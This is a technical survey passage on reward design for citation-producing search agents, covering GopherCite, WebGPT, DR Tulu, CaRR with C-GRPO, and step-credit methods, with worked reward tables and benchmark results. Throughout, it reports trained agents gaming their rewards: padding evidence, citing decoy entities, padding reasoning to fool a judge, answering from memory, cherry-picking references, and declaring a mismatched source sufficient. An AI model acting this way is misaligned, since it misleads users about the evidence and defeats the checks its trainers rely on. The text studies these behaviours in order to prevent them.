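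Even in curated data, people can disagree about which evidence is right. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o each claim with sufficient evidence and kept only the examples where it reproduced both the label and the gold set exactly. This removed about 30 per cent of the data. The filter makes the reward more reliable, but it also means the agents were trained and tested on claims with unusually clear evidence.

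*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids the cost of annotation by using existing citations. Its agent reads a passage from a published paper, searches for the work cited there and has to choose one of the papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent a reference. It gets the full reward if it chooses the paper that the original author cited and nothing otherwise, however it searched. The researchers describe matching the original citation as a proxy for finding the right source. This proxy is imperfect because authors can often choose among several suitable papers.

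### Adding and removing the rewards

He and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the evidence reward. Without it, the overlap between the agent's evidence and the gold set rose for about 40 training steps and then fell. With it, the overlap kept rising. If both runs kept the validity weight, the overlap could have fallen because the agent padded its evidence with extra passages, since that weight depends on finding all the gold passages and extra ones don't lower it.

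He and colleagues also removed the validity weight while keeping the evidence reward. Both models they tested, Qwen and a Llama model of the same size, then gave the correct label together with all the gold evidence less often. After about 60 steps, the Qwen model became much less likely to find all the evidence, and although it gradually recovered, it never caught up with the version that had the weight. They conclude that the model had found a shortcut. The curves fit that explanation, but the measure is very close to what the weight rewards, so some improvement from the weight was to be expected.

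With the full reward, the Qwen model also improved on data outside its training sets. On FEVER, a collection of mostly one-sentence claims, the share of answers with both the right label and the right evidence rose from 19.0 to 49.1 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The gain was smaller on EX-FEVER, a set of more complex claims that resembled part of the training data, where the share rose from 17.6 to 31.7 per cent. About three-fifths of that gain came from claims labelled "not enough information", for which the test didn't require all the evidence. On claims that the evidence refuted, the model still succeeded only 10.7 per cent of the time.

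DR Tulu's results are harder to attribute to the citation reward. On a test of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3 per cent before reinforcement learning to 90.5 per cent after it, and recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6 per cent. A Gemini model graded the test, while a GPT model judged in training, so the agent hadn't merely learned the quirks of its own judge. But the rubric was also part of the reward, and the citation reward was active for only about a third of the 4,000 training steps.

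Shao and colleagues isolated the effect of the citation reward by splitting one training run in two at step 650, keeping the reward on in one branch and turning it off in the other. At step 1,300, the average score over four tests was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the scientific test, where citation precision and recall make up half the score, the scores were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. Keeping the reward on therefore had no visible benefit over those 650 steps. But both branches had trained with the reward until the split, so the comparison can't show the effect of training without it from the start.

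The main run suggests that the habit can fade. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off at step 650 because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance was dropping. There was no second run for comparison, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

*MCite-RL* (2026), which trains an agent that also works with images, reports a clearer benefit. Without a citation reward, citation precision rose slightly as the agent learned to answer, then levelled off early, especially on unfamiliar data. With the reward, performance improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Learning to answer well seems to improve citations only a little by itself.

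### Supported but false

Even a perfect judge of support would accept some false answers. Menick and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. For each question, GopherCite wrote 16 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest. Raters found 59.3 per cent of the chosen answers both plausible and supported. When they judged the same answers without the quotations, and with the correct answers as a guide, they found only 22.2 per cent both true and informative. The figure for the original model, which had no training in citation, was 21.2 per cent.

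When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine and match their answers. The raters had instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they knew these answers weren't literally true, but they marked both as supported.

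Part of the problem is that few people write down the obvious. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow, an agent that must quote a source can support only the false answer that it can. A reward for support then favours the false answer. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the myth that they use only ten per cent.

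Support also depends on the source being right. WebGPT gave true answers to 75 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, more than GPT-3 did. Nakano and colleagues credit this partly to filtering by its search engine, Bing, and partly to instructions telling raters to favour trustworthy sources. WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and in one case told the user that the power of thought can make a wish come true. DR Tulu's citation reward has no term for the reliability of a source, so citing a careless blog earns as much as citing a careful review if both state the claim. A gold set doesn't solve this problem either, because an error in the collection that the annotators used becomes part of the answer treated as correct.

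A claim can also have good support from a reliable source and still misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Suppose an agent finds one study in which a drug worked and three in which it didn't, then writes that the drug works and cites the first study. In DR Tulu's citation reward, the judge that scores support reads only the claim and the cited text, so the other three studies can't affect the score. If the agent mentioned them, it would gain nothing for weighing the evidence and would have more claims to support.

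Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even when those references weren't a fair sample of the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse in more capable models. They also noted that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may check it less.

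As a remedy, both teams suggest a debate in which a second model searches for evidence against the claim and the judge considers both sides. Menick and colleagues add that this could help with claims that no short quotation can establish, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The judge would accept the claim if an opponent with a strong incentive to find a counterexample failed to find one.

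## Does requiring a complete chain of citations reduce shortcut search?

DR Tulu's citation reward covers only the claims that the agent chooses to write, so an agent can ignore half of a question's conditions without losing any of this reward, if it cites good sources for the other half. Zhang and colleagues' method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), instead lists the question's conditions before training and rewards the agent for the share of them that it has supported with cited pages and linked to its answer. This is meant to discourage shortcut search, in which an agent reaches the expected answer without establishing everything that the question asks.

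### From a question to a score

A language model first splits the question into single facts. In each fact, it puts a placeholder for every person, place or thing the agent must find. E0 stands for the final answer, and E1, E2 and so on stand for the rest. The model is told not to guess who or what these are. The method therefore needs only the question and its answer, not a gold set of passages or a list of correct intermediate names. The list of facts stays the same throughout training.

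After the agent answers, a judge model reads the final response and extracts the name it gives for each placeholder. The judge is not allowed to infer names the response doesn't state, and a fact moves to the next step only if the response names everything in it. The names don't have to match those the question's builders had in mind.

Software then extracts up to 20 cited web addresses from the response and collects whatever the agent saw of those pages during its search. The judge reads this material alongside the facts, with the agent's names filled in, and decides whether the material fully supports each fact. An address that never came up in the search adds nothing, because it has no retrieved text.

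The last step is a tracing program. It treats the names and the supported facts as points in a graph, with a line between each fact and every name in it. Starting from the agent's answer, it follows the lines and counts the facts it can reach:

rubric score = supported facts connected to the answer ÷ all facts in the question

Suppose the question is, "A scientist discovered an element named after a country, and the scientist's daughter shared a Nobel Prize with her own husband. In which city was the scientist born?" The facts are:

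1. E1 was born in E0.
2. E1 discovered the element E2.
3. E2 is named after the country E3.
4. E4 is the daughter of E1.
5. E4 shared a Nobel Prize with her husband, E5.

The agent answers "Warsaw". It correctly names Marie Curie, polonium and Poland, but wrongly names Gerty and Carl Cori as the married couple, though they did share a Nobel Prize in 1947. It cites good pages about Curie, polonium and the Coris.

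| Fact with the agent's names | Supported | Connected to "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | yes | yes |
| Marie Curie discovered polonium | yes | yes, through Curie |
| Polonium is named after Poland | yes | yes, through polonium |
| Gerty Cori is the daughter of Marie Curie | no | no |
| Gerty Cori shared a Nobel Prize with her husband, Carl Cori | yes | no |

The program starts at Warsaw and reaches Curie, then polonium, then Poland. It can get from Curie to Gerty Cori only through the fourth fact, which is false and unsupported, so it never reaches the fifth. The rubric score is therefore 3/5. Without the tracing step it would be 4/5, because the agent would earn credit for the fifth fact, which is true but about the wrong couple.

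The tracing also makes some facts affect the score much more than others. If the agent had cited no page for Curie's birthplace, the program could not have traced the chain past Warsaw, and the score would be zero even though the other facts were supported.

### Paying the bonus only for right answers

Zhang and colleagues combine the rubric score with the ordinary answer reward in a method they call C-GRPO. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the weight on evidence:

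R = (1 − a) × outcome + a × outcome × normalized rubric score

They normalize the rubric score by dividing it by the highest rubric score in the group. With a set to 0.3, a right answer earns at least 0.7. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent supported it. Rollouts that break the required format or run too long also earn nothing.

Here are the four rollouts for the earlier question about a Warsaw-born scientist with Nobel Prizes in two sciences. Rollout A supported both conditions, B answered from memory, C supported one condition, and D gave the wrong scientist. The last column shows the effect of replacing D with a second copy of A.

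| Rollout | Rubric score | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.6375) | Advantage | Advantage with a second A instead of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | +0.3625 | +0.82 | +0.78 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | +0.0625 | +0.14 | −1.31 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.85 | +0.2125 | +0.48 | −0.26 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6375 | −1.44 | (none) |

In the original group, the uncited guess still scores above the mean, so the update makes it more likely. The bonus does make A's advantage almost six times B's, whereas the two were equal under the answer-only reward. But the update makes B less likely only when D's failure no longer lowers the mean below 0.7, as in the second group, where the mean is 0.8875 and both B and C fall below it.

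By the same arithmetic, if a share p of the group is right and those answers have an average normalized score of s, the mean reward is p × (0.7 + 0.3s). An uncited right answer receives 0.7, so training discourages it only if the mean exceeds 0.7. Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight. With five right answers, four of them perfectly supported and one an uncited guess, the mean is 0.59 and training reinforces the guess. With six right answers, five of them perfectly supported, the mean is 0.71 and training slightly discourages the guess. The bonus therefore discourages shortcuts outright only when most of the group is right and most of the right answers have better support than the shortcut. On a hard question, such groups may be rare until late in training.

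When every answer in a group is correct, the answer-only reward provides no further training signal, while C-GRPO still gives higher advantages to better-supported rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight in such a group, so a weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages as 0.3.

A drawback of normalizing is that the best-supported right answer can earn the full reward of 1 even if it supports only one fact in five, provided that no other rollout does better. The reward therefore encourages a more complete chain than the rest of the group produced, but doesn't require a complete one.

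Like basic GRPO, C-GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. *STAMP* (2026) corrects this by using citations to trace each supporting document to the search that first returned it, then adjusting the credit for that step. The rollout's reward stays the same.

### Accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 832 search records from a stronger model, then trained it on 2,234 multi-step questions with deliberately vague clues. Each training rollout was limited to 64,000 tokens, including everything the agent read. They tested the agents at that limit and at 128,000 tokens, to allow longer searches.

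The experiments compared C-GRPO with answer-only GRPO and a third method, E-GRPO. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced E-GRPO for near misses, rollouts that identify most of the right people and places but end in a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns up to 0.3, depending on how many names from a gold list appear in the agent's reasoning, relative to the best rollout in the group. Rollouts A, B and C would all still earn 1, so E-GRPO has no direct way to discourage a shortcut that reaches the right answer.

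The four tests were BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the search test xbench-DeepSearch, and the text-only questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants. Each cell gives per cent accuracy at 64,000 tokens, then at 128,000.

| Model and test | Imitation only | Answer-only GRPO | E-GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BrowseComp | 7.7 / 14.1 | 12.9 / 14.7 | 11.5 / 14.5 | 13.9 / 17.5 |
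| 4B, BrowseComp-ZH | 10.1 / 16.6 | 16.6 / 17.5 | 16.5 / 20.2 | 18.2 / 24.7 |
| 4B, xbench | 34.0 / 44.3 | 41.0 / 41.3 | 43.7 / 45.0 | 50.3 / 54.0 |
| 4B, GAIA | 39.5 / 46.0 | 40.5 / 41.1 | 42.4 / 42.4 | 48.9 / 50.2 |
| 30B, BrowseComp | 12.2 / 20.5 | 16.0 / 18.9 | 13.1 / 18.5 | 17.9 / 24.8 |
| 30B, BrowseComp-ZH | 15.8 / 24.7 | 24.1 / 26.1 | 17.1 / 24.0 | 26.0 / 33.3 |
| 30B, xbench | 43.0 / 54.3 | 51.3 / 52.0 | 51.7 / 55.7 | 55.3 / 57.7 |
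| 30B, GAIA | 46.0 / 50.8 | 51.1 / 51.1 | 52.8 / 55.3 | 53.7 / 56.3 |

C-GRPO beat answer-only GRPO in every comparison. Its average lead was 5.1 points for the small model and 2.6 for the large one at 64,000 tokens, and 8.0 and 6.0 points at 128,000. E-GRPO's results were mixed. Zhao and colleagues had found that it beat GRPO on the same four tests by an average of about 2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1 point for a 30-billion one. When Zhang and colleagues reran it, the 30-billion model gained slightly at 128,000 tokens but lost about 2 points at 64,000.

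Doubling the allowed length raised the answer-only agents' average accuracy by only about 1 point, compared with 4 or 5 points for C-GRPO and 7 or 8 for models trained only by imitation. At 128,000 tokens, both models were slightly less accurate on average after answer-only training than before it, as would be expected if they had learned to stop early. The length limit in training probably contributed, because rollouts over 64,000 tokens earned no reward, but C-GRPO had the same limit and lost less of the benefit of extra length.

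DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied both parts of the training reward, but GPT-5-Chat graded the test answers, so the gain in accuracy can't come from learning the quirks of the training judge. GPT-5-Chat also only had to compare a short answer with a reference, which left the trained model little room to persuade it.

### More searching and more support

Under both the answer-only reward and C-GRPO, agents made fewer tool calls (searches, page openings and keyword lookups within a page) early in training, as they learned to finish within the limit. The number then rose slightly and fell again under the answer-only reward, but it kept rising under C-GRPO, whose agents were right at least as often. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a sharp drop in tool calls when a 4-billion-parameter agent was trained on answers alone.

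A drop in tool calls is only weak evidence of shortcuts, though, because a short search can also be efficient. Zhao and colleagues' E-GRPO agents made fewer tool calls than their answer-only agents and were more accurate.

The transcripts show how the two agents handled one training question, which was to name the body that took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues lead from a charity that supports three health organizations, through a city known for its stone buildings, to the road. The answer-only agent recognized the road from the last few clues and finished after 21 rounds. It considered whether the city was Ottawa but left that unresolved, and decided that a citation for the transfer was enough. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, found the charity and cited a page for each link. Both gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

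The extra 20 rounds didn't change the answer here. Thorough checking matters more when the last clues don't settle the question. On a BrowseComp question about a spy who helped a journalist, the answer-only agent gave up after 37 rounds and guessed that the journalist was American. The C-GRPO agent worked for 54 rounds, traced the spy's family and correctly answered "Australian".

Zhang and colleagues present this second case as completely solved, but one of the agent's sources didn't quite match the question. The agent had learned to look for a source for each condition, one of which was that the spy's husband had blown his cover to a group of foreign officers. In its reasoning, the agent noted that its source instead described an old acquaintance, decided that it could cite the page anyway and declared every piece covered.

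The researchers also counted the evidence in the 30-billion-parameter agents' answers. They used BrowseComp questions that all three agents had solved, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results.

| Average per question | Imitation only | Answer-only GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts with every name given | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Of these, supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
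| Of these, connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| All facts in the question | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Answer-only training reduced the number of connected facts by half a fact, and C-GRPO raised it by 0.7. These are the study's most direct measurements of shortcut search, and they favour the bonus. The improvement is modest, since after training for complete chains the agent still connected only about half of the facts, even on questions it answered correctly.

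The reliability of these counts depends on the judge model, which Zhang and colleagues don't name. Their published code sets up DeepSeek as the judge for training and GPT-5 for evaluation, and runs both from the same scoring program, so either could have produced the counts. If DeepSeek did, some of the C-GRPO agent's lead could come from having learned during training what this judge accepts.

A human check of the judge doesn't resolve the doubt. The researchers reviewed the judge's verdicts on ten rollouts and agreed with 97.7 per cent of 128 decisions about names and 95.1 per cent of 164 decisions about support, which means about three errors on names and eight on support. All ten rollouts came from the model trained only by imitation, so none came from an agent trained to score well with the judge. The researchers also don't say whether the errors were mostly facts that the judge wrongly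 accepted, which is the kind of error that training could exploit.

### What each safeguard blocks

Each part of the design blocks a different way to earn the bonus without doing the research. Zhang and colleagues removed three parts, one at a time, from the 4-billion-parameter agent's training and also varied the weight. The figures are for 128,000 tokens.

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA | Average |
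|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full C-GRPO, a = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| No check that names are given | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 34.3 |
| No connectivity check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 |
| Bonus for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.1 |
| a = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| a = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 32.4 |
| a = 0 (answer-only GRPO) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |

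The check on names prevents vague answers. Without it, an agent could write that "a well-known scientist" discovered the element, cite a suitable page and leave the judge to work out who that was. Removing the check lowered scores by 2.3 points on average. A language model still does this checking, and a similar arrangement failed in preliminary runs by Zhao and colleagues. They asked a language model which gold names appeared in an agent's reasoning. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with wordy phrases that sounded relevant, and the judge gave credit for names that weren't there. They switched to exact string matching, which works only with a gold list. CaRR has no such list, but it makes padding less rewarding because the judge considers only the final response, and each name must then pass the checks on support and connection.

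The support check blocks invented names and facts, since the judge has to find them in text the agent retrieved. The connectivity check blocks decoys like the Coris. Zhang and colleagues report that without this check, agents learned to find entities that fitted an isolated fact but had nothing to do with the answer, and average accuracy fell by 4.7 points. They don't say how many decoys there were, so the evidence that this gaming caused the loss is indirect.

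Restricting the bonus to right answers mattered most. When wrong answers could also earn it, average accuracy fell below that of both answer-only GRPO and the model before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to groups with few right answers, which were common early in training. If a group of eight has one perfect rollout, one well-cited wrong answer and six rollouts that ran too long, the rewards are 1, 0.3 and six zeros. The wrong answer's 0.3 is above the mean of 0.16, so the update reinforces it. This simple version lowered accuracy, but other researchers have found ways to reward evidence in failed rollouts.

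The researchers capped citations at 20 to stop an agent from citing many pages in the hope that some would support each fact. They didn't test the training without the cap. The agents in the evidence count cited about four pages on average, so they evidently hadn't adopted mass citation there, but the reward wouldn't have stopped them from citing up to 20. The judge reads all the cited pages together, as in DR Tulu's reward, so an agent isn't penalized for citing unnecessary pages or placing a citation beside the wrong sentence.

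A bonus weight of 0.3 worked best, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger one distracts the agent from finding the right answer. The results are erratic, though, and on BrowseComp a weight of 0.1 did worse than no bonus. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

### Other tests of the same idea

Luo and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. They trained the same two base models with C-GRPO and with answer-only GRPO, but used different questions and a different judge, Qwen-Flash. The gain on BrowseComp almost disappeared. The small model scored 6.7 per cent with answer-only GRPO and 7.0 with C-GRPO, and the large one scored 10.3 and 10.4. C-GRPO still led by 1.3 to 5.7 points on BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and the May 2025 edition of xbench, but it trailed by 2.0 and 2.5 points on the October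 edition. Averaged over all five tests, it led by 1.3 points for the small model and 1.8 for the large one.

These leads are much smaller than the original 8.0 and 6.0. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune C-GRPO carefully, and their agents started from different imitation data. Even so, the bonus seems to help accuracy on most tests, though how much depends heavily on the set-up. Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the count of connected facts, so the finding that matters most for shortcuts still comes from only one study.

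*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule on agents that search large photographs by zooming in. The rule multiplies the outcome by a score for the search, which amounts to setting a to 1, so a lucky guess after a worthless search receives almost no reward. A judge model scores each successful search using a record of how a person searched the same image. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six tests was 44.3 per cent, compared with 34.0 for answer-only training. Most of the gain depended on the human records, since accuracy was only 36.4 per cent when the judge scored searches without them.

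Chen and colleagues also report that answer-only training made searches worse on their hardest test. Accuracy rose from 6.6 to 8.5 per cent, while the judged quality of the successful searches fell from 71.5 to 65.6. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 106 questions, so the quality comparison would be between seven successful searches and nine. Average search quality across all six tests barely changed.

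CaRR needs questions whose conditions someone can list in advance. A question like "Which city was the scientist born in?" can include a dozen explicit clues, but a request for a report on the causes of a war leaves most of its requirements unstated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that the habits an agent learns from the first kind of question carry over to the second. On DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the large C-GRPO agent scored 42.0, against 39.3 for the large answer-only agent. The small C-GRPO agent scored 37.5, against 34.8 for its answer-only counterpart. The grades cover comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, so they don't show whether the C-GRPO agents' citations were better.

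The method also works only if some attempts reach the right answer. If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reward is zero, so the agent gets no credit for an attempt that found nine of the ten facts before going wrong.

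## Should an agent be paid for finding evidence before it answers correctly?

Often every attempt in a group fails, and any partial progress goes unrewarded. Huang and colleagues examined 768 groups of five rollouts saved from short training runs. In 332 groups (43 per cent), all five answers had the same score, so the scores gave the model nothing to learn from. In 183 of those groups, every score was zero.

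One remedy is to reward the agent for finding evidence even when its answer is wrong. But training can then reinforce the wrong answer along with the searches that led to it. Accuracy fell when CaRR's developers let wrong answers earn the evidence bonus. Huang and colleagues also rewarded evidence in failed attempts and saw accuracy rise, but they measured evidence differently.

### Measuring progress before the answer

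Their measure needs questions with a known solution, so they wrote a program to generate 14,000 of them. The program takes facts that appear both in a Wikipedia sentence and in the database Wikidata, and joins them into questions with one to four steps. A language model only writes a description of the starting person or thing, so that the question doesn't name it. Each question comes with its subquestions, the passages that answer them, and a record of which subquestions depend on others.

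Huang and colleagues compare three signals, each running from 0 to 1:

- Evidence coverage is the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved every marked passage.
- Coverage with dependencies counts a subquestion only if it also counts the ones that come before it.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the reference answer, and 0 until then.

One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the Burmese king who reigned from 1171 to 1174. The agent has to identify the king (Naratheinkha), then his father (Narathu), then the father's dynasty (Pagan). In one rollout, the first search returned passages on Naratheinkha, Narathu and Saw Lu. These cover the king's identity and Narathu's dynasty, but the search missed the passage marked as showing that Narathu was the father. Evidence coverage is therefore 2/3. Coverage with dependencies is 1/3, because the dynasty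 doesn't count until the agent has found the link to the father. Answer match should already be 1, since the Narathu passage names the dynasty.

If a later search finds the missing passage, both kinds of coverage reach 1. That search adds 1/3 to plain coverage but 2/3 to coverage with dependencies, because the dynasty then counts too. Retrieving the same passage again adds nothing to any signal. The agent's reasoning and answer don't affect the signals either, so it can't raise them by writing persuasively.

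### Crediting the rollout or the query

The simplest way to use a signal is to add it to the reward for the whole rollout:

reward = answer F1 + 0.25 × final coverage

GRPO then turns this reward into one advantage for everything the model wrote. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that leaves the answer's advantage unchanged and adds credit only to the text of the query that found the evidence. It compares the new evidence from each rollout's first search and standardizes those gains as GRPO standardizes rewards. It repeats this for the second searches, the third and so on. The text of each query then gets:

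query's advantage = answer's advantage + 0.5 × standardized gain × (length of search call ÷ length of query)

Suppose five rollouts each run two searches and all answer incorrectly. Rollout A's first search covers two of three subquestions, and its second adds nothing. Rollout B's first search finds nothing, and its second covers one subquestion. The other three rollouts find nothing. The table shows the standardized gains for the query version before they are multiplied by 0.5 and adjusted for length.

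| Rollout | Whole-rollout version: all text | Query version: search 1 | Query version: search 2 | Query version: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.57 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 0 |
| B | +0.45 | −0.45 | +1.79 | 0 |
| C, D and E | −0.67 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |

The whole-rollout version reinforces A's wasted second search and wrong answer as strongly as its productive first search. The query version reinforces only the two searches that found something, and neither reinforces nor penalizes the wrong answers. But B's search gets as much credit as A's despite finding half as much, because each was the only success at its point in the rollout. An agent that finds everything at once can also lose credit for a later search that only checks the result.

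All the answer scores in a group like this are equal, so the weight of the bonus makes almost no difference to the whole-rollout version. The same is true of C-GRPO when every answer is right.

### More evidence, used about as well

Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each version and tested it on 3,197 questions from seven sets. Answer-only training gave an average F1 of 51.25 per cent.

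| Signal | Credit to whole rollout | Credit to query |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Every version beat answer-only training, and with each of the three signals, crediting the query beat crediting the whole rollout. The best version gained 4.81 points on questions that need several linked facts and 1.23 points on those that need only one.

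The dependency rule apparently lowered scores by 1.38 points when the credit went to the query. That is surprising, because the two kinds of coverage differed at any point in only 310 of 7,680 training rollouts. Huang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the ranking of the signals may be partly due to chance. They also used the seven test sets to guide development, which may make the gains look larger than they are. An earlier study led by Bowen Jin, who also led the work on Search-R1, had found only limited benefits from retrieval rewards.

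A control experiment supports giving credit to the right query. The researchers shuffled credits among different rollouts' searches at the same step, so a useless query could receive the credit for a good one. Average F1 fell to 52.22 for coverage and 50.39 for answer match, which is below the score from answer-only training.

Another control undermines the original argument about failed groups. When the researchers gave query credit only in groups with tied answer scores, coverage reached 52.07. When they gave it only in the other groups, coverage reached 54.02, nearly the full gain. So the credit helped mostly where the answers already differed, by showing the model which searches had been useful. One reason may be that in 148 of the 183 groups in the saved rollouts where every answer scored zero, the attempts didn't differ in coverage with dependencies, so partial credit based on it couldn't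 favor one attempt over another.

The researchers then gave 1,200 further questions to the answer-only agent and the best coverage agent. The coverage agent found 32.0 per cent of the evidence on average, compared with 27.5 per cent for the answer-only agent, and made only slightly more searches (2.55 per question, compared with 2.45). It found all the evidence for 167 questions, compared with 142. But when the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, they answered about equally well. The credit seems to have taught the model to find more evidence but not to use it better, though this comparison is rough because the questions at each level of coverage differed between the agents.

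Higher coverage doesn't always mean the agent has found more of the information it needs. One question was where a historian of visual media had been a professor since 1966. Both agents found a passage that identified the historian as Robert Rosenstone and named his institution, Caltech. This counted as half the evidence, because the program had marked a different passage for the institution. The coverage agent ran another search, with Caltech already in its query, and retrieved that passage too. Its coverage rose from 0.5 to 1, but both agents gave the same correct answer.

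### Valuing a step by the answers that follow

If a designer has no marked passages, the final answer can still provide credit for single steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, introduced ReasonRAG, which pauses an attempt after a step and generates several continuations from that point. The value of the step is the average, over those continuations, of:

answer F1 × decay^(number of steps)

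The decay is at most 1, and a decay below 1 makes longer routes to the same answer worth less. GPT-4o generated the steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from 13,289 pairs of alternative steps with different values. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred text in a pair more likely relative to the rejected text.

ReasonRAG averaged 42.3 per cent F1 on five question sets after training on about 5,000 questions, while Search-R1 reached 40.7 after training on 90,000. In a closer comparison, training ReasonRAG's model with rewards for answers alone gave 28.9 per cent with 5,000 questions and 39.9 with 10,000. This comparison still gives step rewards an advantage, because ReasonRAG learned from GPT-4o's steps while the answer-only model had to find its own. But GPT-4o's help can't be the whole explanation, because training the model only to imitate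 the preferred steps gave 32.0.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TREEPS-RAG*, a different team, avoid the stronger model by having the agent branch during its own training. Its attempts form a tree, and the value of each step is the share of the branches below it that end in a right answer. When several searches from the same point return similar passages, software continues only one of them, so that the branches explore different evidence. The advantage of a step is:

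(2 × its value − average for the question − value of the previous step) ÷ √(number of complete branches below it)

Training on the tree with step credit raised average exact match from 47.7 per cent under answer-only GRPO to 49.1 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 47.0 to 48.7 for an 8-billion one, using the same questions and number of training rollouts. The smaller model scored 46.7 when it trained on the tree without step credit, so the branching alone didn't produce the gain.

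Both methods can still reward reaching the right answer by luck. Averaging over continuations reduces this problem, since a guess that is right one time in ten is worth only 0.1, but it doesn't help when the model reliably remembers the answer. On the question about the Warsaw-born scientist, a model that always remembers Marie Curie gets the maximum value for a step that skips the research. Looking up her birthplace can't raise that value, and ReasonRAG's decay lowers it because the lookup adds a step. With a decay of 0.9, a right answer is worth 0.81 after two steps and 0.73 after three. This kind of credit can therefore be more efficient than an answer-only reward at teaching a model to skip the research. Information-gain rewards also value a step by its effect on the answer, since they measure how much a search raises the model's own probability of the right answer.

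### Judging the step itself

The alternative is to judge whether a step was sound. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge each search in a successful rollout. A search counts if it brought new, relevant evidence and the agent's reasoning at that point was correct. The method, contribution-weighted GRPO, then moves the rollout's credit to the searches that count. If two searches out of four count, those two each get twice the usual advantage and the other two get none.

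Wang and colleagues penalize all searches in a failed rollout equally. They explain that a sensible query may fail because the collection lacks the fact or the search engine can't find it, so blaming particular searches would be unreliable. As a result, a good search in a failed rollout still loses credit.

Average exact match rose from 29.88 to 31.38 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 21.00 to 22.31 per cent for a 1.7-billion one. The test had 400 questions, so the larger gain equals about six questions. Both parts of the judgement seem to matter, because removing either one dropped the larger model's score below that of ordinary GRPO. But the method only redistributes credit within a rollout. Under its formula, the weights become equal again if the judge rejects every search in a successful rollout. An agent that searches fruitlessly and then answers correctly from memory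 therefore gets the same reward as under ordinary GRPO.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses a judge to help determine which steps the model learns to prefer. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled about 110,000 steps as good or bad, based on their logic and how well the retrieved documents supported them, and a smaller judge model learned to predict those labels. Like ReasonRAG, the method explores a tree of possible steps and trains by DPO. It scores each step by the results that followed it, adds 0.3 if the judge approved, and ranks the steps by score.

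The judge raised average F1 over five question sets from 41.9 to 44.1 per cent. Kim and colleagues also measured the share of right answers that followed at least one flawed step. It was 40.3 per cent when the training pairs depended only on final answers and 26.8 per cent with the judge. Both versions' training pairs came from the same trees, so the difference is due to the judge's role in choosing the pairs.

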